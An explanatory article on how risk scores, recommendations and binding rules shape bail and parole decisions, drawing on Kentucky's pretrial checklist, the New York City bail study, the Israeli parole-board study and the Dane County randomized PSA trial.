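# Who decides bail and parole when a risk score is used

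## Scores, recommendations, rules and decisions

Bail comes after an arrest, when a judge decides whether and on what conditions the defendant may go home to await trial. The judge may accept a promise to return (release on recognizance), demand money bail (a sum the defendant must pay or pledge before leaving jail), or refuse release. Parole comes after conviction, when a board decides whether a prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence outside prison, under supervision. In the United States, judges and parole boards often first consult a risk assessment tool, a fixed procedure that turns facts about a person into a score for the chance of a missed court date, a new arrest or a return to prison.

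A risk score leads to release or detention only through people's decisions. Someone chooses the cut-off between "moderate" and "high", someone may attach a recommendation or a binding rule to the level, and someone makes the order to release or detain. These are usually different people, and much of the argument over whether "the algorithm" decides comes from confusing their roles.

Most of these tools are also simpler than the word "algorithm" suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on courts and prediction, found that most instruments in use rely on old statistical methods and amount to adding up points. They could identify only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

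### What the judge and the board must decide

A bail decision is mostly a prediction of whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble until then. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the legal aim as setting the lowest bail that secures the defendant's return and the public's safety. Money bail is formally a condition of release, but defendants who can't pay it stay in jail. In August 2018, police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on drug, gun and traffic charges (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Even a few days in jail can make a defendant lose their job, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

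Parole boards make a similar prediction but weigh other factors too. *Parole in Perspective* (Wang, 2025), a survey for the advocacy group Prison Policy Initiative, covered the 35 states where boards still have discretion to grant parole. The boards range from three members in Alabama to 21 in California, small panels handle much of the work, and the governor helps appoint the members in 34 of the 35 states. The most common standard, used in 24 states, is whether there is "a reasonable probability" that the applicant will not break the law. But all 35 boards must also consider the seriousness of the crime, the applicant's criminal history or both, so a board may refuse someone it thinks quite safe. Eligibility for parole gives a person only the right to be considered, and more than 200,000 people in US prisons are past their eligibility date. Wang found grant rates from 4% of applicants in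 South Carolina to 76% in Wyoming.

### One error is visible and the other is not

A judge deciding bail can err by releasing someone who then misses court or commits an offence, or by jailing someone who would have returned to court and harmed nobody. Only the first error can be observed, because nobody can see what a jailed person would have done if released. Outcomes are therefore known only for the people judges release, which researchers call the selective labels problem. The same problem arises when parole boards deny parole.

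Albright builds this asymmetry into a small model of the judge. Let *p*ₘ be the chance that a defendant released without money bail misses court or gets arrested, and *c*ₘ the cost to the judge if that happens. Let *p*_d be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *c*_d the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The judge sets money bail when

*p*ₘ × *c*ₘ > *p*_d × *c*_d.

The model assumes that judges care only about their reputations. If a defendant on money bail gets out and offends, the judge's reputation doesn't suffer, because the harsh decision looks justified. When *c*ₘ is large and *c*_d is small, even a modest risk is enough for the judge to choose money bail. Caring only about reputation is a strong assumption, since some judges surely worry about the people they jail, but it does reflect which mistakes reach the newspapers. Parole boards face the same pressure.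 Wang notes that after a parolee commits a notorious crime, people call for more board members with law-enforcement experience.

Jailing people who would have caused no trouble may well be a more common error than releasing people who go on to fail, though it is invisible. An official of the Kentucky court system's pretrial service reported in an August 2011 newsletter of the state's public defender agency (Kentucky Department of Public Advocacy, 2011) that low-risk defendants on release came back to court and committed no new crime 94% of the time, and moderate-risk defendants 89% of the time. High-risk defendants failed 17% of the time. If the high-risk people whom judges jailed were like those they released, jailing 100 of them would prevent 17 failures and hold 83 people who would have caused no trouble. That assumption is doubtful, because judges decide whom to jail partly on things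 no form records, and the figures came from unpublished data held by the agency that ran the tool. Still, a brief from the Pretrial Justice Institute, written when the non-profit still promoted such tools, also described failure rates as typically low, even among defendants labelled high risk.

### A points tool in full

Kentucky used the form below from March 18, 2011 until it changed tools in July 2013. The form is a checklist that anyone can score by hand. The state's pretrial service built it by fitting a regression model to its own court records. *Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument Validation*, a 2010 study of the earlier 13-question form, had found a strong association between that form's risk levels and actual failures.

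The last column shows how an invented defendant scores. Police have arrested him for a Class D felony, the lowest grade of felony. He moved to the county eight months ago and works part-time in a warehouse. He has another case pending and one old misdemeanor conviction, and he missed one court date in the misdemeanor case.

| Question | Points for yes | Points for no | Invented defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
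| 1. Verified local address, and living in the area for the past 12 months? | 0 | 2 | No: 2 |
| 2. Verified sufficient means of support? | 0 | 1 | Yes: 0 |
| 3. Current charge a Class A, B or C felony? | 1 | 0 | No: 0 |
| 4. New charge while another case is pending? | 7 | 0 | Yes: 7 |
| 5. Active warrant for failure to appear or, if not, a prior failure to appear for a felony or misdemeanor? | 2 | 0 | Yes: 2 |
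| 6. Prior failure to appear for a criminal traffic violation? | 1 | 0 | No: 0 |
| 7. Prior misdemeanor convictions? | 2 | 0 | Yes: 2 |
| 8. Prior felony convictions? | 1 | 0 | No: 0 |
| 9. Prior violent crime convictions? | 1 | 0 | No: 0 |
| 10. History of drug or alcohol abuse? | 2 | 0 | No: 0 |
| 11. Prior conviction for felony escape? | 3 | 0 | No: 0 |
| 12. On probation or parole from a felony conviction? | 1 | 0 | No: 0 |
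| **Total** | | | **13** |

Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24, the maximum, as high, so this man is at the top of the moderate band. More than half of his points come from the pending case, in which no court has convicted him.

### Who controls each step

The first step is entering the facts. In Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant within 12 hours of arrest and checked the answers. For a yes on the first question, Albright reports, at least five people, reached through the defendant's cell phone, had to confirm the address and the twelve months. A part-time job was enough for a yes on the second, but only if the officer could verify it. If nobody answers the phone at the warehouse, the invented defendant gains a point and becomes high risk. Defence lawyers also have some control over the facts entered, and the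 Kentucky Department of Public Advocacy urged its lawyers to attend first appearances partly so that they could correct the data.

The officer who computes the score only adds up points. Whoever set the weights made the real choices. Here that was the pretrial service, which made a pending case worth seven points and a violent conviction worth one.

The high level began at a score of 13 until March 17, 2011, when the cut-off rose to 14. Several weights also changed that day, so the two versions are hard to compare directly. No statistic can determine where the cut-off should be. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice normative rather than empirical, because lowering the cut-off means jailing more people who would have done no harm, and raising it means releasing more who will.

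The fourth step is to attach a consequence to the risk level. The Kentucky legislature did this with House Bill 463, in force from June 8, 2011, which recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for the rest. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk. Before the law, judges had allowed release without money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation meant to match that practice would have covered only scores below 4, whereas the law covered scores below 14. The legislature could have chosen either cutoff without changing the risk predictions.

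Finally, the judge makes the order. In Kentucky, judges usually did this within 24 hours of booking, in a phone call that lasted a few minutes and did not include the defendant. The officer told the judge the risk level but not the score, so a judge who heard "moderate" could not know that this man was one point from "high".

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that a defendant may remain in jail even after a release order, because of other charges, an immigration hold or a psychiatric evaluation.

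Dozens of US jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points-based tool that the Arnold foundation funded. It uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own framework for turning scores into recommendations. Two defendants with identical scores can therefore get different recommendations in different counties, and the tool's designers have no say in that.

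### Four arrangements

Albright sorts the ways of using a tool into four, from the least to the most reliant on it.

| Albright's arrangement | Name | What the official can do |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic information | Human-only decision | Decides without seeing a score |
| Predictions | Score-informed decision | Sees the score and makes of it what they like |
| Predictions with recommendations | Recommendation-guided decision | Sees both, and may depart from the recommendation (an override) |
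| Binding rules | Rule-bound decision | Cannot depart from the outcome in that case |

Kentucky moved from the second arrangement to the third in June 2011 without changing the form or the levels. Albright estimates that the recommendations increased release without money bail by 30 to 40% in cases near the cut-off. The fourth arrangement can remove the official from the case entirely, as in Louisiana, where since 2024 a score can prevent a parole hearing.

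Recommendations and rules are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. The classification depends on whether anyone may depart from the outcome once the score is known, however strongly the law is worded. In Hawaii the parole board must release an applicant whom the tool rates low risk, unless certain exceptions apply or the board shows good cause to refuse. Because the board can still refuse in an individual case, this is a recommendation, though the board bears a heavy burden if it refuses. Kentucky's 2011 law was similarly ambiguous. It said that the court "shall" release low- and moderate-risk defendants, but left it to the court to find whether a defendant was a flight risk or a danger. The current version, *Pretrial release and bail options of verified and eligible defendant*, also leaves that finding to the court, which "shall consider" the risk assessment in making it.

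### Two tests of who decides

Two thought experiments help to show who is deciding. One changes the score but keeps the same official, and the other changes the official but keeps the same score. If the outcome changes, whatever was changed helped determine it. Only the score can change the outcome in a rule-bound decision, and only the official can in a human-only decision. In the two middle arrangements both can, even in the same case. One judge might release the invented defendant at a score of 13 and keep him in jail at 14, while another might keep him in jail at either score.

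Real courts offer rough versions of both tests. For the first, Kentucky defendants with 13 and 14 points differed very little, but only those with 13 had a recommendation. Their label also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the recommendation's effect. For the second, some courts randomly assign cases to judges who differ in leniency.

Courts and vendors can most easily report the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the outcome matched the recommendation, but it is neither of these tests. Suppose a tool recommends release for 80 of 100 defendants and detention for 20. A judge who never sees the recommendations releases 66 of the 80 and 4 of the 20. She has matched the tool in 66 releases and 16 detentions, an agreement rate of 82%. If she does see the recommendations, she releases 72 of the 80 and 3 of the 20, and the rate rises to 89%.

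The score may have changed only seven outcomes, even though the judge appears to do as the tool suggests. That is the number if every change was towards the tool: six more releases and one more detention. The score's influence, meaning the share of outcomes that would have differed had she not seen it, would then be 7%. But changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals, so the number could be higher. In the first group, she might have released all 14 people she would otherwise have detained, and detained 8 she would have released. In the second, she might have detained 4 she would have released, and released 3 she would have detained. As many as 29 changed outcomes could therefore produce the same totals. Only a comparison that holds everything but the score constant can narrow the range.

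A judge who copied every recommendation would pass the first test, since her decisions would always follow the score. But this would change only 18 of her 100 decisions, because she already agreed with the other 82 recommendations. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind (2025)* formalizes this distinction with a model that gives each judge a default decision, made independently of the tool, and a degree of responsiveness to the recommendation. Responsiveness is only a lower bound on how often decisions match recommendations, because a judge who ignores a recommendation will often make the same decision anyway.

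In a trial in four Utah counties, Imai and colleagues randomized whether the judge received the PSA for each defendant. The judge decided from paper files, without hearing arguments from either side. Their figures for 9,855 cases imply that decisions matched the recommendation (release on recognizance or not) about 42% of the time when the judge had not seen it and about 48% when the judge had. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the PSA. When judges departed from the recommendation, they usually required cash bail for a defendant recommended for release. This happened in 46% of all cases in which they had seen the recommendation.

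### Three senses of responsibility

Asking who is responsible for a bail or parole decision can mean asking who caused the outcome, who held legal authority over it, or who has to answer for it. The two tests concern who caused the outcome. The law determines who holds authority, and a judge who follows every recommendation without thinking still holds all of it. Having to answer for a decision means having to give reasons to somebody who can act on them, such as an appeal court, a governor or the voters.

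Kentucky's 2011 law separated influence over release decisions from authority and accountability for them. The legislature's recommendation caused some releases that would not otherwise have happened, but judges kept the authority to decide. The Kentucky Department of Public Advocacy read the law as requiring a judge who refused release to a low- or moderate-risk defendant to make written findings, which an appeal court could overturn if the evidence did not support them. But according to Albright, in practice a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the pretrial officer on the phone, and "flight risk" was enough.

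Political blame also shifted. On Albright's reading, a judge who follows a recommendation to release someone can blame the legislature if the release goes wrong, and this lowers *c*ₘ in the model above. The evidence for this motive is partly anecdotal. New York City judges have said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for his removal after a defendant given low bail that did not fit the risk assessment went on to kill. These cases suggest that officials face less blame when they follow a recommendation than when they depart from it.

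The invented defendant's case shows how far the three can diverge. Suppose the officer could not reach the warehouse by phone, the total came to 14, and the judge, hearing "high", set bail that the defendant cannot pay. If the same judge would have released him at 13, the unanswered call helped cause his detention. The judge had all the authority and, under the 2011 law, was given no recommendation that would have to be explained if rejected. The officer will have to account for the missing point only if a defence lawyer checks the second line of the form.

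## New York City bail judges and Israeli parole boards: people deciding without a predictive algorithm

A judge who decides bail without a score still predicts what the defendant will do, but the file records only whether the judge released the defendant or set bail. Researchers have to use those decisions to infer how well people decide without a score. Economists studying bail in New York City asked whether judges jailed the right people. Management researchers studying parole in Israel asked whether rulings depended on the time of day the board heard the case. Both studies are famous and need more qualification than they usually get. For example, the New York judges did have some help from a tool.

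### Missed court dates in New York, 2008 to 2013

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) analyzes 758,027 cases from five years of New York City arrests in which a judge had to decide about release. Judges released 73.6% of these defendants, of whom 15.2% later missed a court date. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, so the main model predicted only missed court dates. The paper calls a missed court date a "crime" for convenience, so its headline result, a cut in crime of up to 24.8%, refers to missed court dates.

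Their model used machine learning, specifically gradient-boosted decision trees, whereas most courts use checklists. A decision tree sorts defendants through yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person has an earlier arrest, and gives a prediction at the end of each branch. Boosting adds many small trees together, fitting each new one to the errors of the earlier ones. On Kentucky's form, a prior missed court date was worth two points for any defendant, but in a tree its weight can depend on the person's age or current charge. The inputs were the charge, the criminal record and age. They excluded race and anything a judge might notice in the courtroom.

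The economists tested the model on 110,938 cases held out from its training data. It predicted that 62.6% of the riskiest 1% of defendants would miss court. Judges released 48.5% of this group, and 56.3% of those released did miss court, so the model was roughly right about them. This does not prove that the judges were wrong, because a judge may have recognized the risk and decided that preventing a missed hearing did not justify jail.

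### Checking strict judges against lenient ones

The selective labels problem arises only when the model would release someone whom the judge jailed. If the model would jail someone whom the judge released, the effect is easy to work out, since a person in jail can't skip court. For the people whom judges jailed, a researcher could estimate outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. But judges see things that the records lack, such as a gang tattoo, an example Kleinberg and colleagues give. If judges jail everyone with the tattoo, this estimate will make the people they jail look safer than they are.

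To get round this, the economists used the courts' work rosters, because which judge a defendant faced depended largely on who was sitting that day. Within the same borough, courthouse, month and day of the week, lenient and strict judges saw defendants who looked alike on average. Yet the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants and the strictest fifth released about 60.6%. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) put this gap at nearly 25 percentage points, citing the later journal version of the study, which they co-wrote.

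If each group of judges hears 1,000 similar defendants, the most lenient group releases 829 and the next group releases 763. The second group jails 66 more people and has 9.9% fewer missed court dates. If the model instead selects which 66 of the 829 to jail, missed court dates fall by 20.1%. The model can also match the stricter judges' 9.9% reduction by jailing only 28 of the 829. This comparison doesn't require guessing any outcomes, because the lenient judges released everyone the model selects from.

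This also helps show whether judges misjudged risk or simply tolerated it. If the second group had ranked defendants as the model did and merely used a lower cut-off, all its extra detainees would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only about a third did, and the rest came from lower in the model's ranking, including people whose predicted risk was quite low.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting dangerous people, which would have made the model look better than it was. They trained a model only on people whom lenient judges had released, then used it to predict outcomes for people whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had screened better, the predicted risks would have been too low, but they were about right. This is fairly reassuring, although it cannot rule out every difference in what judges notice.

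### Releases that happened only in a simulation

The study's best-known figures come from a more ambitious exercise, in which the model ranks every defendant and releases the safest, including people judges had jailed. The table shows the results per 1,000 defendants.

| | Released | Jailed | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 736 | 264 | 113 |
| Simulation, jailing as many people | 736 | 264 | about 85 |
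| Simulation, with as many missed court dates | 846 | 154 | 113 |

No judge used the algorithm in these cases, and the simulation assumes that judges would have followed it every time. It also has to estimate outcomes for the people whom judges jailed from the outcomes of those they released, a step that the comparison of lenient and strict judges avoided. Kleinberg and colleagues tested how much the results depend on these estimates by assuming that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. Even then, the algorithm could have produced either roughly 14% fewer missed dates or 19% fewer people in jail, which are 58.3% and 44.2% of the original reductions. The gain survives mainly because most of it comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges released, whose outcomes are known.

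A judge might also care about things other than missed court dates. In the simulation, ranking defendants by that risk alone would also have reduced rearrests by 11.1%. The data did not include jobs or family circumstances, so it is harder to account for judges' concern with those. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received bail guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges' decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges' did. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already getting what they wanted would have ignored the guidelines. This is weak evidence, because a judge might follow a guideline only for the protection from blame that Albright describes.

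### The checklist in the judge's papers

New York's judges already received a release recommendation based on a six-item checklist that the New York City Criminal Justice Agency, a non-profit, had developed. The items were whether the defendant had a phone, a New York-area address, a full-time activity such as work or school, an earlier warrant for missing court, another open case, and someone coming to court in support. According to ideas42 (2021), a behavioural design group, the agency used its assessment to recommend for or against release on recognizance from 2003 to 2019, and the recommendation appeared on a sheet of paper in the packets that judges and lawyers received.

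Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they compared their algorithm with judges plus whatever the judges took from the checklist, so their human baseline was a recommendation-guided decision. It is hard to tell how much this matters. The checklist sorted people only roughly by risk. Among those arrested for felonies, 7% of the people it recommended for release missed court, compared with 16% of those it did not recommend. The agency's own analysis suggested that its recommendations accounted for 18% of the variation in judges' decisions, but some of that variation would have existed without them, since judges can see a missing address or an open case for themselves. Judges entirely on their own would have done worse than the study found if the checklist improved their choices, and better if it misled them.

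The economists repeated the simulation on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. They say most of these counties gave judges no such tool, which makes the comparison closer to a human-only baseline. The simulated algorithm produced 18.8% less crime at the same release rate, or 24.5% fewer people in jail at the same crime rate, with "crime" now covering rearrest as well. But the data did not identify judges, so the economists could not compare strict judges with lenient ones, and the result depends more on outcomes borrowed from released defendants. A cleaner baseline needs a court that withholds the score from the judge in randomly chosen cases, as one in Dane County, Wisconsin, did.

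### What later work found in New York

Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, reanalyzed the same 758,027 decisions using a method that allows for judges having their own aims or knowing things that aren't in the data. Courthouse News reports his estimate that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The estimate does not measure how much better an algorithm would do, and it leaves open the possibility that many of the other judges released risky people knowingly.

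Kleinberg and colleagues found that they could constrain their algorithm so that the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail did not rise, with almost no loss of performance. But *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) found that a machine-learning model, also built on New York data and also without race as an input, recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Both findings can be true, because the racial make-up of a jail is little evidence of whether two equally risky people got the same treatment. In judges' own decisions, discrimination explains around two-thirds of the gap between Black and white release rates, according to an estimate cited by Ludwig and Mullainathan.

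New York eventually adopted a new tool, which Ludwig and Mullainathan helped develop. Machine learning set its weights, but users see an ordinary weighted sum. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency lists eight factors, six from the criminal record and two on community ties. These produce a score, and the recommendation depends on both the score and the charge. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023, and the tool recommended release on recognizance in 88% of them. Judges often disagreed with the tool, whereas the 2017 simulation had assumed they would always follow its algorithm. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports that in felony cases, judges followed release recommendations about half the time when the charge was nonviolent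 and less than a third of the time when it was violent.

### Parole rulings before and after a meal

In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) tested 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards for consistency. This avoided the selective labels problem because the test did not require knowing what prisoners did later. According to Columbia Business School (2011), where Levav taught, the rulings were made by eight experienced judges, observed on 50 days over ten months. A morning snack and a lunch break divided each day into three sessions.

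At the start of a session, about 65% of rulings favoured the prisoner. The share fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break. The fall remained when the researchers controlled for the seriousness of the offence, earlier imprisonment, months served and participation in a rehabilitation programme. They suggested, cautiously, that making repeated decisions tires judges, and that tired judges choose the easiest option and leave the prisoner where he is. A break provides both food and rest, so the pattern alone can't show that hunger caused the fall, though the study is usually remembered for the "hungry judge".

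All this depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) summarizes a 2011 response by Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, who interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each session, and they were less likely to get parole at any time of day. Boards might also try to finish all the cases from one prison before stopping. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted when they controlled for legal representation, but Glöckner points out that they did not say whether it was still as steep.

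Glöckner objects that scheduling could produce much of the pattern even if the judge never tired. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. He simulated a judge who makes no errors but won't begin a case that would run past the break. With five minutes left, only 12% of favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. Out of 100 waiting cases, 36 of them deserving parole, the judge could finish about four of the deserving ones and 29 of the others. The favourable share therefore falls from 36% of the waiting cases to about 13% of those she can finish, although her standards have not changed. She then starts the next session with the long case she put off, which raises the share of favourable rulings just after the break.

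This requires the judge to guess how long a case will take, and Danziger and colleagues say the boards did not know the details of the next case. Glöckner answers that a rough cue, such as the thickness of the file or whether a lawyer is present, would be enough. He also tried a version without foresight, in which the judge stops once a case has run over time. The decline disappeared, but it returned when he dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original study did, and let each ruling depend slightly on the one before.

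The simulation shows only that an untiring judge could have produced the pattern, but there are other reasons to doubt the size of the effect. A fall from 65% to 5% is about 1.96 standard deviations, while 23 laboratories that tried to reproduce mental depletion found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a more believable example of an irrelevant influence, in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win. Fatigue may well have had some effect on the Israeli rulings, but they are poor evidence that a prisoner's chances fall almost to zero before lunch.

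### A named decider with unstated reasons

When an official decides without a score, it is clear whom to blame or appeal against, but much less clear what to dispute. Kentucky's form gave a defence lawyer a line to check and a cut-off to cite. A judge doesn't have to state a cut-off, and it may be visible only in the pattern of that judge's orders. Kleinberg and colleagues tried to infer such cut-offs from the people whom stricter judges jailed and lenient ones released. Using a method they call somewhat arbitrary, they estimated a cut-off of about 40% predicted risk for the second most lenient group of judges and 31% for the strictest. A defendant with a 35% chance of missing court might therefore be released or jailed depending on the judge.

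A judge's reasons for a particular order are even harder to recover. The economists also trained a model to imitate the judges, using only the recorded facts and no information about who later missed court. The model chose whom to jail better than the judges did, even when it was trained on a single judge's cases. Judges sometimes departed from their usual practice, perhaps because of a defendant's manner or their own mood, and these departures made their predictions worse on average. But any one departure might have been right, and an appeal court could not easily tell from a single file.

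Differences between judges show up only across many cases. Law360's *Study Shows NYC Judges Who Are More Likely To Incarcerate* describes an analysis of more than 48,000 New York cases from January 2020 to June 2022, when judges had the new tool's recommendations. After allowing for 16 other factors, the researchers identified 14 judges whose defendants were substantially more likely to be detained. They called on court administrators to publish more data on judges' decisions. Without that data, a defendant assigned to one of the 14 judges has little chance of showing that another judge would have released him.

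## Dane County, Wisconsin: the same court with and without the score

Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes the state capital, Madison, ran an experiment that showed how bail decisions differed with and without a risk score, a comparison New York's court records could not provide. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a randomly chosen half of bail hearings and decided the other half without it. The PSA moved some decisions towards its recommendations, but researchers found no effect on new arrests, missed court dates or time in jail.

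### Two kinds of hearing in one courtroom

Court commissioners, who handle first appearances before a judge takes over the case, made the bail decisions. Anyone still in jail after a felony arrest had to appear before a commissioner, as did people arrested for misdemeanors who had not paid the standard bail for their offence. The commissioner chose between cash bail and a signature bond, the local name for release on recognizance. Wisconsin has no bail bondsmen, so defendants given cash bail must deposit the sum with the court themselves.

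Something like a coin flip divided the cases into two halves, according to Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, an interim report to the county. In one half, the commissioner received a paper printout with the risk score. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer had access to the same information, according to Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) in a summary of the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. In the other half, nobody in the courtroom had the score.

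The printout gave two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a flag for an elevated risk of a violent arrest. It also gave a recommendation on bail and supervision from the county's own decision-making framework (the "DMF" in the reports' titles). The trial therefore compares decisions people made alone with decisions they made with a recommendation. No hearing had the scores without the recommendation, so the results can't separate the effects of the two.

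Dane County made other changes to its pretrial system at about the same time, such as shortening the wait between arrest and hearing and sending more text-message reminders of court dates. Comparing the years before and after the PSA would have mixed the effects of these changes with those of the PSA, but the changes affected both halves of the trial alike.

### Decisions moved in both directions

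The most careful analysis of the commissioners' decisions is Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* It covers 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. The researchers left out repeat arrests because a commissioner might remember a defendant's earlier printout in a later hearing that was supposed to go without one. A longer draft, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives these counts:

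| PSA recommendation | Commissioner's decision | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| **Total** | | **943** | **948** |

Commissioners matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when they had not seen it and in 75.5% when they had the printout. The difference is 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0 and a 95% interval of roughly 1.7 to 9.5 points. So the printout influenced decisions but, as in Utah, most of the agreement would have occurred without it.

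The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, at about 25% with or without the printout, because two opposite shifts cancelled out. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, commissioners required cash from 15% of defendants if they didn't have the printout and 11% if they did. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the share of defendants who got a signature bond anyway fell from 57% without the printout to 48% with it.

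The final report found the same pattern. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for a new arrest, 45% got a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference, rising from 19% without the printout to 30% with it. The interim report also found that bail types and amounts varied less with the printout, an effect it called strong. This consistency could matter to defendants worried about which commissioner they get, although more consistent decisions aren't necessarily better.

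### What counts as a mistake

To measure whether decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues first define a correct one. They ask what the defendant would do if released on a signature bond. If he would stay out of trouble, a signature bond is correct, and if he would be arrested for a new crime, cash bail is correct. There are then two kinds of mistake:

- A false negative is a signature bond for someone who goes on to be arrested.
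- A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond.

The misclassification rate is the share of all cases with either mistake, counted equally. People who think one mistake is worse can instead use a weighted loss, FN + *w* × FP. FN and FP are the shares of false negatives and false positives, and *w* is how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a release that ends in an arrest.

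Court records show the false negatives but not the false positives, which is the selective labels problem again. The problem remains even when a defendant pays bail and goes home, because he might have behaved differently on a signature bond.

Randomization gets round part of the problem. The invented table below shows how, with 1,000 defendants in each half.

| PSA recommendation | Commissioner's decision | Without the printout | With the printout |
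|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 560, of whom 90 arrested again | 580, of whom 95 arrested again |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 90, unknown | 70, unknown |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 190, of whom 60 arrested again | 150, of whom 45 arrested again |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 160, unknown | 200, unknown |

Without the printout, 750 people get a signature bond and 150 of them are arrested again. These 150 are false negatives, and with the printout there are 140. A false positive is someone required to post cash who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Defendants were assigned to the two halves at random, so each half should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Without the printout, 600 of them get one, and with it 590 do. Nobody knows the total number of such people in each half, but whatever it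 is, the printout adds about ten false positives. If it is 700, for example, commissioners needlessly required cash from 100 people without the printout and 110 with it.

In this example the printout removes ten false negatives and adds ten false positives, so the misclassification rate doesn't change. Someone who thinks a needless cash bail is twice as bad as a release that ends in an arrest would say the printout made things worse.

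### What the PSA would have done alone

No defendant in the trial had bail set by the PSA alone. But the researchers know what it recommended for each defendant, so they need to consider only the cases in which the commissioner disagreed with it.

Take the half without the printout. If the PSA had decided, the 190 people in the third row would have got cash bail. That would have removed 60 false negatives and created 130 false positives. The 90 people in the second row would have got signature bonds, and an unknown number of them, *k*, would have been arrested. Each of those *k* is a new false negative, and each of the other 90 − *k* is one false positive fewer. Compared with the commissioners' own decisions, then:

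change in false negatives = *k* − 60

change in false positives = 130 − (90 − *k*) = 40 + *k*

This half of the trial alone allows any *k* from 0 to 90, but the other half narrows the range. Among the 650 people recommended for a signature bond, both halves should contain the same number who would be arrested if given one. In the half without the printout, that number is 90 + *k*. In the half with the printout, it is at least 95, the number who were arrested, and at most 165, the total if all 70 people given cash bail would also have been arrested on a signature bond. So *k* must be between 5 and 75.

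The PSA alone would therefore produce between 45 and 115 more false positives than the commissioners. False negatives could fall by as many as 55 or rise by as many as 15. The PSA would certainly require cash from more people unnecessarily, but it is unclear whether it would make more mistakes overall, since the total could be anywhere from 10 lower to 130 higher. The real analysis also uses the defendants' characteristics, which can tighten these limits, called bounds, and allows for sampling error.

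### The printout did not make commissioners more accurate

In the real data, the printout made no statistically significant difference to the commissioners' misclassification rate, false negatives or false positives. The 95% intervals all include zero, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the estimates as relatively precise. They also found no significant difference when they analyzed white and non-white defendants, and women and men, separately. They found no significant evidence that commissioners who had the printout departed from it in the right cases.

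The PSA alone would have done worse than the commissioners. It would have required cash bail from significantly more people who would not have been arrested again, while the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. The result was clearest for non-white defendants, for whom the PSA alone also had a significantly higher misclassification rate. For white defendants, the results were inconclusive. The PSA does not use race as an input. The New York model didn't either, and it still favoured white defendants over equally risky Black defendants.

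How much this counts against the PSA depends on *w*. When the outcome is any new arrest, the data favour the commissioners if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in an arrest. Below that, the comparison is ambiguous. The data did not favour the PSA at any weight the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. For new violent arrests, the threshold in the draft is only 0.35. Only 5% of cases ended in a violent arrest, but the PSA recommended cash bail in more than a third, so most of those recommendations would count as mistakes.

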